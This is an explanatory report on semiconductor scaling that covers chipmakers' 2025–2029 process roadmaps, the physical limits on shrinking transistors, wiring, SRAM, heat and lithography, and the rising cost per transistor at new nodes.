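Intel introduced backside power in 2025 with its 18A process. Intel (2026) reported that, compared with similar wiring on the front of the chip, the technique reduced the area of a wired-up circuit by 11% and sudden voltage dips by a factor of ten. Chips could run up to 6% faster or use over 15% less switching power. Switching power is proportional to the square of the voltage, so if the whole power saving came from lower voltage, the supply voltage would be about 8% lower.

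TSMC's version, Super Power Rail, arrives with its A16 process and connects the power wiring directly to each transistor's source and drain. Reports differ on how much work this creates for chip designers. According to 李, in *专为AI高性能计算设计，台积电1.6nm级A16工艺目标Q4量产*, an August 2026 report on a Chinese financial news site, A16 keeps the gate density of the previous process, so customers may avoid a large redesign. IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026), a Chinese technology site's report on a TSMC forum in Munich, describes extra design work that is worthwhile only for large, power-hungry chips, currently AI chips. Heat is also a problem, because a thinned wafer has less silicon to spread it sideways.

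The next planned change is the complementary FET, or CFET, which stacks the n-channel and p-channel transistors of a CMOS pair in one footprint. Until now the two have sat side by side. Ghani and colleagues expect stacking to raise density more than 1.5-fold. In June 2026 Intel demonstrated working CFET inverters with gates 45 nanometres apart, built on a single wafer.

Stacking transistors increases density but doesn't improve any term in the two formulas. If each transistor uses as much energy per switch as before, 1.5 times as many transistors per unit of area produce 1.5 times as much heat. The factory must also build the upper transistor without damaging the lower one, and connect wires to both.

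### Denser layouts with the same transistors

Chip designers assemble logic from a library of ready-made blocks called standard cells, such as an inverter or a two-input logic gate. The cells sit in rows and share a common height. Engineers measure this height in tracks, the number of horizontal wires that fit across a cell. A cell's width depends on the spacing between gates. Reducing either dimension fits more transistors on a chip, and the height can be reduced without shrinking the transistors. Cutting a cell from nine tracks to six, for example, reduces its area by a third.

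Manufacturers can shorten a cell by giving each transistor fewer fins. Holt gives 42 nanometres as the spacing between fins in Intel's "14 nm" process, so removing one fin from each of the n-channel and p-channel transistors would save 84 nanometres of height. But fewer fins carry less current. With Kuhn's example fin, going from three fins to two cuts the channel width from 330 to 220 nanometres. Restoring that width requires fins about 78 nanometres tall instead of 50, which are harder to manufacture and add capacitance.

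Another way to raise density is to move the gate's contact, the metal plug that connects the gate to the wiring. Designers used to place this plug on a strip between the two transistors, because a slightly misplaced plug above the channel would touch the neighboring source or drain contact. If the manufacturer covers gates and source-drain contacts with different insulators, it can cut through one without opening the other. The plug can then sit above the channel, and the strip can shrink. Intel announced this step for its "10 nm" process in 2017.

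Manufacturers call this joint work on layout and process "design-technology co-optimization", and it now accounts for a large part of each advance. Intel's 18A offers cells 180 and 160 nanometres high, both with 50-nanometre gate spacing, and 12.5% more of the shorter cells fit into the same area. Cell height can shrink only so far, because a cell still needs enough tracks to connect its transistors, and a FinFET needs at least one fin.

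Gate spacing has shrunk slowly. It fell from 70 nanometres in Intel's "14 nm" process of 2014 to 50 nanometres in 18A eleven years later, a reduction of about 30%, which was traditionally achieved in a single process generation.

### Production in late 2026

TSMC's newest process in volume production, N2, is its first with gate-all-around transistors and entered production in late 2025. According to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), N2 accounted for 3% of wafer revenue in the second quarter, while the FinFET processes from "7 nm" to "3 nm" accounted for 74%. The company expected N2 output to rise steeply in the second half of the year.

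The table lists TSMC's own claims for its new processes. heise online's *Global market leader* and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) report most of them. A chip can have either the listed speed gain at the same power or the listed power saving at the same speed.

| Process | Compared with | Faster by | Or less power by | Density | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
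| N2 | N3E | 10–15% | 25–30% | × 1.15 | late 2025 |
| A16 (backside power) | N2P | 8–10% | 15–20% | × 1.07–1.10 | around the end of 2026 |
| N2U | N2P | 3–4% | 8–10% | × 1.02–1.03 (logic only) | 2028 |
| A14 | N2 | 10–15% | 25–30% | × 1.2 | 2028 |
| A13 | A14 | no figure | no figure | × 1.06 | 2029 |
| A12 (backside power) | A16 | no figure | no figure | no figure | 2029 |

N3E and N2P are improved versions of the "3 nm" and "2 nm" processes. Most of the density figures are for a typical mix of 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analogue circuits. The density of logic alone rises slightly more, because SRAM and analogue circuits shrink less. TSMC (2025) claimed a logic-density gain of more than 20% for A14, and Tom's Hardware reports 23%.

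Dates for TSMC's A16 process differ because a process can be ready before customers have chips to make with it. Kevin Zhang, TSMC's deputy co-chief operating officer, said in April 2026 that A16 would be ready that year and volume production would begin in 2027. IT之家 reported that at the Munich forum in late November, TSMC expected large-scale production to start around the end of the year and the first chips to go on sale about a year later. Nvidia is reportedly the first customer.

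A14's claimed gains also depend on the baseline. TSMC claims up to 14% more speed or 23% less power than N2P, IT之家 reports. TSMC says N2P uses 36% less power than N3E and N2 uses up to 30% less, so N2P uses about 9% less power than N2. A 30% saving for A14 over N2 is therefore about 23% over N2P. On the July earnings call, C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said that test chips had reached close to 90% of the target transistor performance. Trial production of A14 is due in 2027.

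A13 is almost purely a geometric shrink that reduces every length by 3% and area by about 6%. TSMC (2026) promises that customers can reuse their A14 designs on it unchanged. A12 adds backside power to the A14 family. TSMC thus now develops one line of processes for phones and personal computers, with small, cheap-to-adopt improvements every year, and another for AI and other high-performance chips, with larger improvements every two years. In *Apple, Nvidia, and TSMC*, the analyst Hutcheson (2026) calls this the first split in the industry's roadmap since the first national roadmap appeared in 1992.

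Intel's 18A combines gate-all-around transistors with backside power, which TSMC will first offer together in A16. An improved version, 18A-P, entered risk production, the trial stage before volume manufacturing, by June 2026. Intel claims it runs 9% faster or uses 18% less power than 18A. Its cell heights and gate spacing are the same as 18A's, so it adds little density. In 2025, Intel made further spending on the successor, 14A, depend on finding outside customers.

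Samsung's equivalent of N2 is SF2, which uses the company's second generation of gate-all-around transistors and keeps the power wiring on the front. In 2024 Samsung scheduled SF2Z, a version with backside power, for 2027. All About Circuits reported outside estimates of logic density of about 313 million transistors per square millimetre for N2, 238 million for 18A and 231 million for SF2. By these estimates, TSMC's process is about a third denser than the other two, although all three companies class their processes as "2 nm" or smaller.

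### Gains per generation, then and now

In the 1990s, chipmakers aimed for the full Dennard gain in every generation. According to Holt, the time between generations had varied from one to five years, and the industry made a concerted effort that decade to reach a two-year cycle.

| | 1990s target | N3 to N2 (TSMC's claims) | N2 to A14 (TSMC's claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years between generations | 2 | 3 | about 3 |
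| Speed | +43%, at half the power per transistor | +10–15%, at the same power | +10–15%, at the same power |
| Power at the same speed | −65% | −25–30% | −25–30% |
| Density | × 2 | × 1.15 | × 1.2 |
| Density growth per year | 41% | 5% | 6% |
| Years to double density | 2 | about 15 | about 11 |

The middle column slightly understates recent progress. TSMC compares N2 with N3E, which followed the first "3 nm" process by about a year. From N3E to N2, density grew by about 7% a year, and at that rate it would double in about ten years. However, manufacturers usually base their figures on a favourable test circuit, so a finished chip may gain less.

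Equivalent scaling and better lithography kept transistor density growing at close to its old pace for about a decade after Dennard scaling ended, even as growth in clock speed slowed. The spacing between fins still shrank by the traditional factor of 0.7 between Intel's 22-nanometre process and its 14-nanometre process, which reached the market in 2014. Holt argued in 2016 that density had recently grown faster than its historical rate.

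Stacked transistors offer the largest density gain now in prospect. Ghani and colleagues expect them to increase density 1.5-fold, more than the combined gain of about 1.4-fold over the two generations from N3E to A14. None of the processes that TSMC has scheduled through 2029 uses them. Wei estimated that developing a new process, building the factories and reaching high output takes five to seven years.

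## The physical barriers that remain

The remaining physical barriers differ in scope. Some apply only to silicon MOSFETs, and a new material, shape or layout can shift these limits. Others apply to any switch that stores a bit by keeping charge behind an energy barrier. Landauer's limit applies to any computation that erases information. The broader the limit, the further today's chips are from it. Heat, wires and memory cells already constrain chips, but a transistor still uses tens of thousands of times the thermodynamic minimum energy for switching.

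### Tunnelling from source to drain

In a switched-off transistor, heat lifts a few electrons over the energy barrier in the channel. If the channel is short enough, electrons also tunnel straight through the barrier. Prentki, Harb and colleagues (2022), in *Tunneling leakage in ultrashort-channel MOSFETs*, use a standard approximation for the probability:

T ∝ exp( −2L √(2m(φ − E)) / ħ )

Here L is the length of the barrier, φ its height, E the electron's energy, m the electron's effective mass (the mass it appears to have inside the crystal) and ħ the reduced Planck constant. Because L is in the exponent, tunnelling is negligible in a long channel but grows very quickly as the channel shortens.

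A barrier 0.3 electronvolts high gives an on-current about 100,000 times the off-current. At room temperature, heat lifts about 9 electrons in a million over it. If the effective mass m is a fifth of a free electron's mass, which is roughly right for silicon, about one electron in 100 billion tunnels through a barrier 10 nanometres thick. This rises to about 4 in a million at 5 nanometres and 44 in a million at 4 nanometres, well above the thermal leakage. Each nanometre removed raises tunnelling about twelvefold.

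In silicon, the gate loses control of the channel before tunnelling takes over. In *Ab-initio-NEGF Fundamental Roadmap for Carbon-Nanotube and Two-Dimensional-Material MOSFETs*, Afzalian (2025), at the Belgian research centre imec, simulated a silicon sheet 4.4 nanometres thick that worked down to a gate length of about 11 nanometres at 0.6 volts. A single layer of molybdenum disulphide, which is thin enough for the gate to control well, reached about 4 nanometres. In *Classical-to-Quantum Crossover in 2D TMD Field-Effect Transistors*, Chen and Lin (2025) are less optimistic about such materials. They simulated tungsten diselenide with platinum contacts and found that tunnelling dominated the off-current below about 9 nanometres, so they recommend a channel about 10 nanometres long.

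Intel has built silicon transistors with gates shorter than Afzalian's limit. Gianfagna (2024), in *Intel Presents the Final Frontier of Transistor Architecture at IEDM*, describes single-sheet gate-all-around test transistors with 6-nanometre gates and silicon as thin as 1.5 nanometres. At that gate length there is no room for the usual layers that set the threshold voltage, so Intel had to engineer a different metal. According to Semiconductor Digest, thinning the silicon below 4 nanometres brought little further gain in gate control, and Intel's team considers 3 nanometres the practical limit. In *Systems Foundry for the AI Era*, Intel says the result leaves significant headroom.

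Prentki and colleagues propose surrounding the ends of the source and drain with a high-k insulator, which lengthens the depletion regions there and so thickens the barrier. In their simulations, a silicon wire 2 nanometres across with a 2.3-nanometre channel had a subthreshold slope near the 60-millivolt limit, about half that of the same device insulated with silicon dioxide instead. But they applied only 50 millivolts to the drain, far less than a working circuit would, and sheets 5 nanometres thick performed much worse than the wires.

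Leakage through the gate insulator may also return. *Efficient Simulation of Gate Leakage Currents in Ultra-scaled Transistors from First Principles* (2026) lists it as a possible major limit for future processes, because insulators keep getting thinner.

Production gates are still about 20 nanometres long, so tunnelling does not yet prevent shorter ones. However, shortening them brings little gain.

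### Gate spacing will stop shrinking before tunnelling matters

The distance from one gate to the next has to hold a gate, a metal contact and two insulating spacers. If that distance is 42 nanometres and the gate takes up 12, the contact and spacers take up the other 30. Halving the gate to 6 nanometres would shorten the distance by only 14%. The contact can't shrink freely, because its resistance rises as its area falls.

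Industry roadmaps have forecast this stop for years. Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*, a 2017 report, cited a white paper that predicted there would be no room left for contacts after about 2024 and that channels would stop shrinking at about 12 nanometres. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* reports that imec's current roadmap puts the stop at around 2030. The last column below shows gate spacing multiplied by cell height, a common measure of the area that logic takes up.

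| Generation | Expected | Gate spacing (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Relative area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2025 | 48 | 132 | 1.00 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 0.82 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 | 98 | 0.65 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 0.53 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 0.42 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 0.31 |

Under Imec's plan, logic density grows 3.2-fold in 13 years, doubling about every seven and a half years. Most of the gain comes from shorter cells, and from A7 onwards shortening them further depends on stacking the two transistors of each CMOS pair. This is a research plan rather than a product commitment, so its dates are more likely to slip than to move earlier.

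### Too few atoms to average out

The threshold voltage of a conventional transistor depends on the number of dopant atoms in its channel, and these atoms land at random. A flat channel 30 nanometres long, 60 wide and 20 deep, doped at 3 × 10^18 atoms per cubic centimetre, contains about 108 dopant atoms. This number varies randomly by roughly its square root, or about 10%. If a designer halves every dimension and doubles the concentration, as Dennard's rule requires, the channel contains 27 dopant atoms and the variation rises to 19%.

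This problem returns when gates are very short, even in nearly undoped channels like those of FinFETs, because dopants diffuse in from the source and drain. In a channel 6 nanometres long, 15 wide and 3 thick, a single stray atom gives a concentration of 3.7 × 10^18 per cubic centimetre, more than the deliberate doping in the flat transistor above. Gianfagna reports that stray dopants weakened the gate's control and slowed the electrons in Intel's devices. With a better doping process, the current of a transistor with an 18-nanometre gate responded 34% more strongly to the gate voltage.

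Channel thickness also matters more as the channel gets thinner. In a very thin channel, quantum confinement widens the silicon's band gap and raises the threshold voltage, as Lammers explains in a conference report. Shalf and Leland (2015) estimate in *Computing beyond Moore's Law* that a silicon atom takes up about half a nanometre. At that size, a 3-nanometre sheet is only about six atoms thick, and a one-atom error changes its thickness by about a sixth. Gate-all-around transistors have less of this variation than FinFETs because crystal growth controls the thickness of a sheet more evenly than etching controls the width of a fin.

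### Wires and contacts

Shrinking improves a transistor in some ways but only makes a wire worse. A wire's resistance is inversely proportional to its cross-sectional area, so halving its width and height quadruples its resistance per millimetre. Its capacitance per millimetre hardly changes. If the wire also becomes half as long, its delay stays the same while the transistors around it speed up. If it still has to cross the whole chip, its delay quadruples.

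Two further effects raise the resistance of narrow copper wires. The first is the barrier layer, a lining that keeps copper atoms from escaping into the insulator and that manufacturers cannot thin in proportion to the wire. The closest wires in "2 nm" processes are 24 to 26 nanometres apart, centre to centre, according to the technology site Wccftech, so each is about 12 nanometres wide. If such a wire is 24 nanometres high and has 2 nanometres of lining on its sides and bottom, copper fills 61% of its cross-section. If the wire shrinks by a quarter, to 9 by 18 nanometres, and the lining stays the same thickness, copper fills only 49%. The resistance per millimetre then rises 2.2-fold, compared with 1.8-fold if the lining had shrunk in proportion.

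The other effect is scattering. Electrons in bulk copper travel about 40 nanometres between collisions, so in a 10-nanometre wire they keep hitting the walls and the boundaries between copper crystals, which raises the copper's resistivity. In 2006 Dennard and colleagues expected this to matter only after several more generations. IEEE's *The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2020) reported that wire resistance was increasing exponentially. It forecast that processor clocks would rise from 3.1 gigahertz in 2020 to 3.5 in 2025, then fall to 2.9 in 2034, and attributed this mainly to wire resistance and the small gap between supply and threshold voltage.

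Designers respond by using thicker wires for long distances and by inserting repeaters, which are extra gates that refresh the signal. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, estimated that repeaters make up 50 to 80% of all gates in high-performance chips. These gates occupy area and use power without computing anything.

Wires also use much of the energy. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives typical figures of about 150 femtojoules for an arithmetic operation on 16-bit numbers and about 600 for sending one bit across a chip. Reading one bit from DRAM, the main memory outside the processor, takes about 5,000 femtojoules, so fetching a 16-bit number takes over 500 times as much energy as computing with it. On-chip wire capacitance has stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre since at least 2007. A better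 insulator between the wires could cut it at most fourfold, because the permittivity of silicon dioxide is only about four times that of a vacuum.

New metals and the backside power wiring now in production relieve part of the problem. Stacking transistors makes another part worse because contacts to the lower transistor must be deep and narrow, which raises their resistance and capacitance.

### SRAM cells

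An SRAM cell stores one bit in six transistors. Four of them form two inverters that hold each other's state, and two connect the cell to the wires for reading and writing. The cell must keep its bit during a read but allow it to be changed during a write, so the relative strengths of its transistors must be balanced. Random variation disturbs that balance, especially at low supply voltages. SRAM is affected most because it uses the smallest transistors and a chip contains hundreds of millions of cells.

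The layout methods that shortened logic cells help little here. Once a transistor has only one fin, designers cannot remove any more, so the cell can shrink only as fast as the fin and gate spacings do.

| Process | Year | SRAM cell area (µm²) | Bits per mm², cells only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "7 nm" | 2018 | 0.023–0.025 | 40–43 million |
| "2 nm" | 2025 | 0.021 | 48 million |
| A14 (reported target) | 2028 | below 0.017 | over 59 million |

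Wccftech gives the first row, and Design & Reuse's *TSMC plans A14 production for 2028* gives the other two. Real memory blocks hold fewer bits per square millimetre, because they also contain read and write circuits. The cell shrank by 9 to 16% over the three generations from "7 nm" to "2 nm". If it had halved each time, as it once did, it would now measure about 0.003 square micrometres.

The A14 target would be an improvement of about 19%, but it is only a goal reported in the press. Even if TSMC reaches it, memory will take up a growing share of each chip. If a chip is half logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analogue circuits, doubling the logic density alone shrinks it by only a quarter and raises SRAM's share to 40%.

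### Heat

A chip can give off only as much heat as its cooling can carry away. Zhirnov, Cavin and colleagues (2003) reviewed the cooling options for a chip that must stay below about 125°C in *Limits to Binary Logic Switch Scaling*. The estimated limit for liquid cooling was about 1,000 watts per square centimetre, and a 1981 experiment had removed 790 by forcing water through tiny channels in the silicon. They considered several hundred watts achievable in practice. The industry roadmap of the time projected 93 watts per square centimetre for 2016 and listed this among problems with no known solution.

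At its full 700 watts, Nvidia's 814-square-millimetre H100 gives off an average of about 86 watts per square centimetre. That is roughly the level the industry once had no solution for, but it is still well below what laboratory cooling can remove.

The harder problem is getting the heat from the transistor to the coolant. Some parts of a chip run far hotter than the average. Gate-all-around transistors conduct heat poorly because insulator and gate surround each thin sheet. Tom's Hardware reports that stacked transistors will produce more heat per unit of area and make it harder for the heat to escape.

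The 2020 roadmap projected that each generation would cut energy per switch by 11% and chip area by 28%. Over the five steps from 2020 to 2034, density would rise 5.2-fold and energy per switch would fall to 56%, so power density at a fixed clock speed would almost triple. IEEE calculated that a chip held to constant power density would run at only 0.8 gigahertz on average in 2034. Better cooling could recover some of the lost speed, but it would not reduce the electricity bill, and a phone cannot use water channels.

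### EUV lithography: resolution and random errors

A lens can't focus light to an arbitrarily small spot. By the usual rule, the finest detail is about λ/(2NA), where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. The older lithography tools use 193-nanometre light and have an NA of 1.4, which gives a limit of 69 nanometres. Yet Markov points out that chipmakers used this light for the 45- to 22-nanometre generations and later for 14. They distorted the patterns on the mask so that the blurred image came out right, and split one pattern over several exposures.

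EUV lithography uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Standard tools have an NA of 0.33 and high-NA tools 0.55, so the rule gives 20 and 12 nanometres. With the same mask techniques, the practical limits for half the spacing between lines are about 13 and 8 nanometres, or full spacings of 26 and 16 nanometres. The tightest wires of a "2 nm" process are at the limit of what a standard tool can print in one exposure.

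High-NA tools have drawbacks besides their price. They expose only half the area at a time, about 430 square millimetres, so a chip the size of the H100 would need two exposures joined with great precision. They also keep the image sharp over a depth 2.8 times shallower, which requires a thinner layer of resist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer.

Random errors are a separate problem that better optics only partly solve. An EUV photon carries 14 times the energy of a 193-nanometre photon, so the same dose contains one-fourteenth as many photons. At a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, about 20 photons fall on each square nanometre, and a contact hole 13 nanometres square receives about 3,450. If the resist absorbs a fifth of them, 690 photons define the hole, and that number varies randomly by about 4%. This variation is harmless for a single hole, but on a chip with ten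 billion holes, the one that absorbs the least light gets about a quarter less than intended and may not open.

Halving the relative random variation in the number of photons that reach each feature takes four times the dose, and so a much longer exposure per wafer. A high-NA tool prints sharper edges, which makes each feature less sensitive to dose errors, but at the same dose an 8-nanometre hole collects only 38% as many photons as a 13-nanometre one. Manufacturers therefore have to trade off resolution, speed and defects at small sizes.

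Imec expects chipmakers to adopt high-NA at the A14 generation, which matches Intel's plans but not TSMC's. If TSMC keeps to its plan, it will show that high-NA saves exposures but is not yet a physical requirement. Imec thinks the industry might need tools with an even higher NA for A3, in about 2038.

### An argument about any switch that moves charge

A better material or tool could ease every barrier so far. Zhirnov and colleagues asked what would remain if engineers had a perfect switch. Their model has one electron, two wells and a barrier between them. A transistor fits it, with the source and drain as wells and the channel as the barrier. Kumar (2015), in *Fundamental Limits to Moore's Law*, restates the calculation for room temperature:

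1. **Energy.** Heat carries the electron over a barrier of height E with probability exp(−E/kT). The bit is lost once that probability reaches one half, so E must be at least kT ln 2, about 0.017 electronvolts.
2. **Size.** By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, an electron confined to a width x has a momentum of at least about ħ/x. An electron with energy E has momentum √(2mE), so x is at least ħ/√(2mE), or 1.5 nanometres.
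3. **Speed.** The uncertainty principle for energy and time gives a switching time of at least ħ/E, or 0.04 picoseconds.
4. **Density.** One switch in every square of 1.5 nanometres makes 4.7 × 10^13 switches per square centimetre.
5. **Power.** Density times energy divided by time comes to about 3.7 megawatts per square centimetre.

The surface of the Sun emits about 6,000 watts per square centimetre, about 600 times less. Tunnelling adds (ħ ln 2)²/(8ma²) to the minimum energy for a barrier of width a, which raises it by about a quarter at 1 nanometre and doubles it at half a nanometre. Zhirnov and colleagues calculated a power density of 5 to 10 megawatts per square centimetre.

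Refrigeration does not help. At 77 kelvin the minimum energy falls to about a quarter of its room-temperature value, but a perfect refrigerator needs 2.9 joules of work to move each joule of heat to a room at 300 kelvin. This work brings the total back to the room-temperature value. The tunnelling term does not fall with temperature, so adding the refrigerator's work makes it almost four times as large.

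Under several assumptions, they concluded that future chips would have to trade density against speed, and that no other charge-based switch could go much beyond CMOS.

The calculation assumes that half of all bits may be wrong, which lowers the energy the switch needs. Ten billion switches, each operating a billion times a second, perform about 3 × 10^26 operations a year. Limiting them to one error in that time requires a barrier about 61 kT high, or 88 times the minimum. By steps 2 to 5, power density rises with the cube of the energy, so a reliable switch at full density and speed would be far hotter than one at the minimum energy.

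Zhirnov and colleagues found that their ideal switch, scaled to the density and speed of the roadmap's last transistors, gave off about as much heat as the roadmap's 93 watts per square centimetre. This assumes that every switch is packed and toggled at the limit, and no real chip comes near that. At the minimum energy, kT ln 2, that much heat takes about 3 × 10^22 switching events per second in each square centimetre, over 10,000 times the H100's rate. The H100 has one transistor per 10,000 square nanometres and a clock period of about 550 picoseconds, and perhaps a tenth of its transistors switch in each cycle. If each switching event used only the minimum energy, a chip of that density and speed would use about 0.04 watts. The agreement with the roadmap is therefore weak evidence about chips whose transistors are idle most of the time.

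**The 1.5-nanometre limit applies to the lowest-energy switch, not to every switch.** Lent, Liu and Lu (2006), in *Bennett clocking of quantum-dot cellular automata*, disputed it as a general minimum. Zhirnov and Cavin (2007), in *Comment on 'Bennett clocking of quantum-dot cellular automata'*, responded that the relation between momentum and kinetic energy always holds. Lent replied that a higher barrier permits a smaller switch, that their argument implies small molecules would be unstable, and that researchers had already built working molecular switches below 1.5 nanometres. Lent's position is stronger on this point, because the 2003 paper that proposed the limit also notes that raising the energy gives a smaller and faster switch but produces more heat.

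**The energy used to change the barrier need not all turn into heat.** Changing the barrier means charging a capacitor through a resistance, and Zhirnov and Cavin argued that this must waste energy in proportion to the barrier's height. Lent answered that resistance, like friction, is always present but sets no fixed minimum loss. If the voltage rises over a time t much longer than the circuit's own delay RC, the loss is about CV² × RC/t, which falls as t grows. Lent's physics is correct, so the 2003 result applies only to circuits that discharge abruptly, as ordinary CMOS does. Lent conceded that slowly charged CMOS may be too slow for most uses.

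Both sides agreed in 2007 that the argument does not depend on charge. A switch based on electron spin needs the same barrier energy. The argument therefore applies to any fast switch that discards its stored energy, and its lasting result is the trade-off between density, speed and heat.

### Landauer's limit and how far away it is

In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, which is 2.85 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. Erasure forces two possible states into one, which lowers the entropy of the memory. By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. Markov notes that experiments confirmed the principle in 2012. A computation that never erases anything avoids the limit, but it must keep all its intermediate results.

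Ho and colleagues list the energy for switching a CMOS gate as 100 attojoules to 100 femtojoules, which is 35,000 to 35 million times Landauer's limit. The figure for the H100 is similar. If a tenth of its 80 billion transistors switch in each cycle at 1.83 gigahertz, its 700 watts come to about 48 attojoules per switch, including the wires, or about 17,000 times the limit. The H100's switching energy is only about 200 times the 61 kT barrier that reliable operation requires.

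Markov warns against reading such gaps as room for improvement. Many fundamental limits are so loose that they have no bearing on real computers. Two calculations from basic physics, for example, would allow Moore's law to continue for another 150 and 600 years. Other limits look tight until engineers find a way around an assumption behind them, as they did with the diffraction of light.

Markov considers the limit set by signal speed reasonably tight because real chips already spend most of their time and energy moving data. In t steps, a signal on a flat chip can reach an area proportional to t². The units in that area can each perform t operations, so the chip completes at most about t³ operations that contribute to one result. A task of 10^12 operations therefore needs at least about 10^4 steps, however many processors work on it. In three dimensions the bound is t⁴, and the same task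 needs at least about 10^3 steps. Stacking gives this gain only if the number of layers can grow without limit, which heat prevents.

### How much energy efficiency is left

Ho and colleagues estimated the ceiling for CMOS by adding two costs for each arithmetic operation, switching transistors and charging wires:

E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Q is the energy per transistor switch, N the number of switches (and of wires charged), C the wire capacitance per unit length, L the average wire length and V the supply voltage. Drawing random values from a range for each quantity gives a distribution with a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule on 4-bit numbers. Converted to 16-bit numbers, this is about 207 times the H100's efficiency, with an uncertainty of about a factor of five in either direction (roughly 40 to 1,000 times).

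Wires account for most of the energy use. With transistors alone, the middle of the efficiency range would be about four times higher. The result therefore depends on how short the wires and how low the voltage can be, and the most favourable values assumed for both are very optimistic. The shortest wires assume gates 2.5 nanometres apart, whereas the spacing on imec's roadmap for 2038 is 39 nanometres. The lowest voltage is 0.1 volts, at which even an ideal transistor could carry only about 46 times as much current when on as when off. Ho and colleagues treat leakage as negligible and acknowledge that a better model would include it at low voltages.

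A more cautious version uses the same formula with the dimensions projected for 2038. With a gate spacing of 39 nanometres, wires five times that length, today's capacitance, 0.6 volts and 300 switches per operation, the ceiling is about 11 times the H100's efficiency. The efficiency of graphics processors has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, they would reach an 11-fold gain by the early 2030s and a 207-fold gain by the early 2040s. Both figures assume ordinary processors that discharge their circuits abruptly and keep memory separate from logic. Neither counts the savings from software that needs fewer operations.

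### Which barriers bind now

Heat is the most pressing barrier because it already limits how fast a chip runs and how much of it can work at once. The subthreshold slope keeps the supply voltage from falling enough to solve this, and no scheduled process changes that. Wires are the second barrier, since their resistance and capacitance cancel much of the gain from better transistors and set the estimated ceiling on efficiency. SRAM ranks third because its cells are still shrinking slightly and designers can move some memory to a separate chip.

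Gate spacing should become the main obstacle to density around 2030, after which growth depends on stacking. Lithography can print the dimensions planned for that period, so it is not an absolute barrier, but its random errors reduce yield and require slower exposure. Variation also hinders scaling by keeping voltages and safety margins higher than otherwise necessary.

Source-to-drain tunnelling may never limit silicon transistors, though it is often named as the end of Moore's law. If gates stay 42 nanometres apart through the mid-2030s, there is little reason to make them shorter than 10 nanometres. The limits of Zhirnov and Landauer are even further off, because wires and supply voltage would limit a chip built from today's kind of transistor long before either one did.

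## Rising costs and the shrinking number of leading-edge chipmakers

Transistor scaling can reach an economic limit before a physical one, when a new process node is technically possible but costs more than it is worth to customers. For decades this limit hardly mattered, because each new node made transistors cheaper and the saving alone justified the move. Without that saving, customers move only if they are willing to pay for more speed or lower power.

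### What a new node costs

Tom's Hardware reports that an EUV lithography machine costs around $200 million (*Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*) and that the high-NA version costs more than twice as much. A leading-edge factory needs many of these machines, along with tools for etching, coating and inspection, and costs $20 billion to $30 billion in all.

Factories differ in size, so their total costs are hard to compare. In *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, the technology analyst Bajarin (2026) estimates that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month requires about $16 billion in capital for TSMC's N5 ("5 nm") process and $28 billion to $30 billion for N2 and A16. Part of the increase comes from new equipment for gate-all-around transistors and backside power. Chipmakers could reuse 60 to 70% of their tools at the last major transition, but Bajarin finds that this share is falling sharply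 at the newest nodes.

Five years of full production at that rate makes three million wafers, so the capital comes to about $5,300 per wafer at N5 and $9,300 to $10,000 at N2. Materials, electricity, staff and research cost extra. If the factory runs at half capacity, the capital cost per wafer doubles, because the machines cost the same whether or not they are running.

A processed N2 wafer sells for at least $30,000, 10 to 20% more than an N3 wafer, according to 董's *追随三星，台积电所有制程，涨价10~15%？*, a 2026 report on a Chinese financial news site. TSMC does not publish its prices, so such figures come from analysts and customers.

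The chip's designer also pays a one-off design cost, however many chips it sells. New Electronics' *The economics of chip manufacture on advanced technologies* points out that a more expensive design is worth paying for only if the new chip is much cheaper to make. Suppose moving to a new node adds $200 million to the design cost and saves $4 per chip. The move pays for itself only after 50 million chips, more than most products sell. If the new chip costs as much to make as the old one, there are no savings to offset the added design cost, so the designer has to charge more for a faster or more efficient product.

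### When wafer prices rise faster than density

The economist Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, writes the cost of a transistor as a product of two factors:

cost per transistor = processing cost per unit area of working silicon × area per transistor

Each new node used to halve the area per transistor. The cost of processing a square centimetre of silicon rose by 5.5% a year between 1983 and 1998, but a growing share of the chips worked. Makers also occasionally switched to larger wafers, which spread the same processing steps over more silicon. The cost per unit area of working silicon therefore stayed almost constant. On that basis, the cost of a transistor fell by 21% a year when a new node arrived every three years, and by almost 30% a year when one arrived every two years.

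Chip factories were already getting more expensive in those years, a trend the industry nicknamed "Moore's second law". *Rising Wafer Fab Costs and Moore's 2nd Law* (2003) explains why the cost per transistor still fell. But the last change of wafer size, to 300 millimetres, came in about 2002. Chipmakers expected to introduce 450-millimetre wafers at the 22-nanometre generation but never did.

Density also grows much more slowly now. The table compares a hypothetical old-style generation with the move from N3 to N2, using the reported wafer prices and TSMC's claimed density gain.

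| Move | Wafer price | Density | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old-style generation (invented) | × 1.20 | × 2 | × 0.60 |
| N3 to N2, 10% price difference | × 1.10 | × 1.15 | × 0.96 |
| N3 to N2, 20% price difference | × 1.20 | × 1.15 | × 1.04 |

Suppose an N3 wafer costs $25,000 and carries 10 trillion working transistors, while an N2 wafer costs $30,000 and carries 11.5 trillion. The cost per billion transistors then rises from $2.50 to $2.61, assuming the same share of chips works on both processes. If 75% work at N3 but only 70% at N2, the cost per transistor rises by another 7%.

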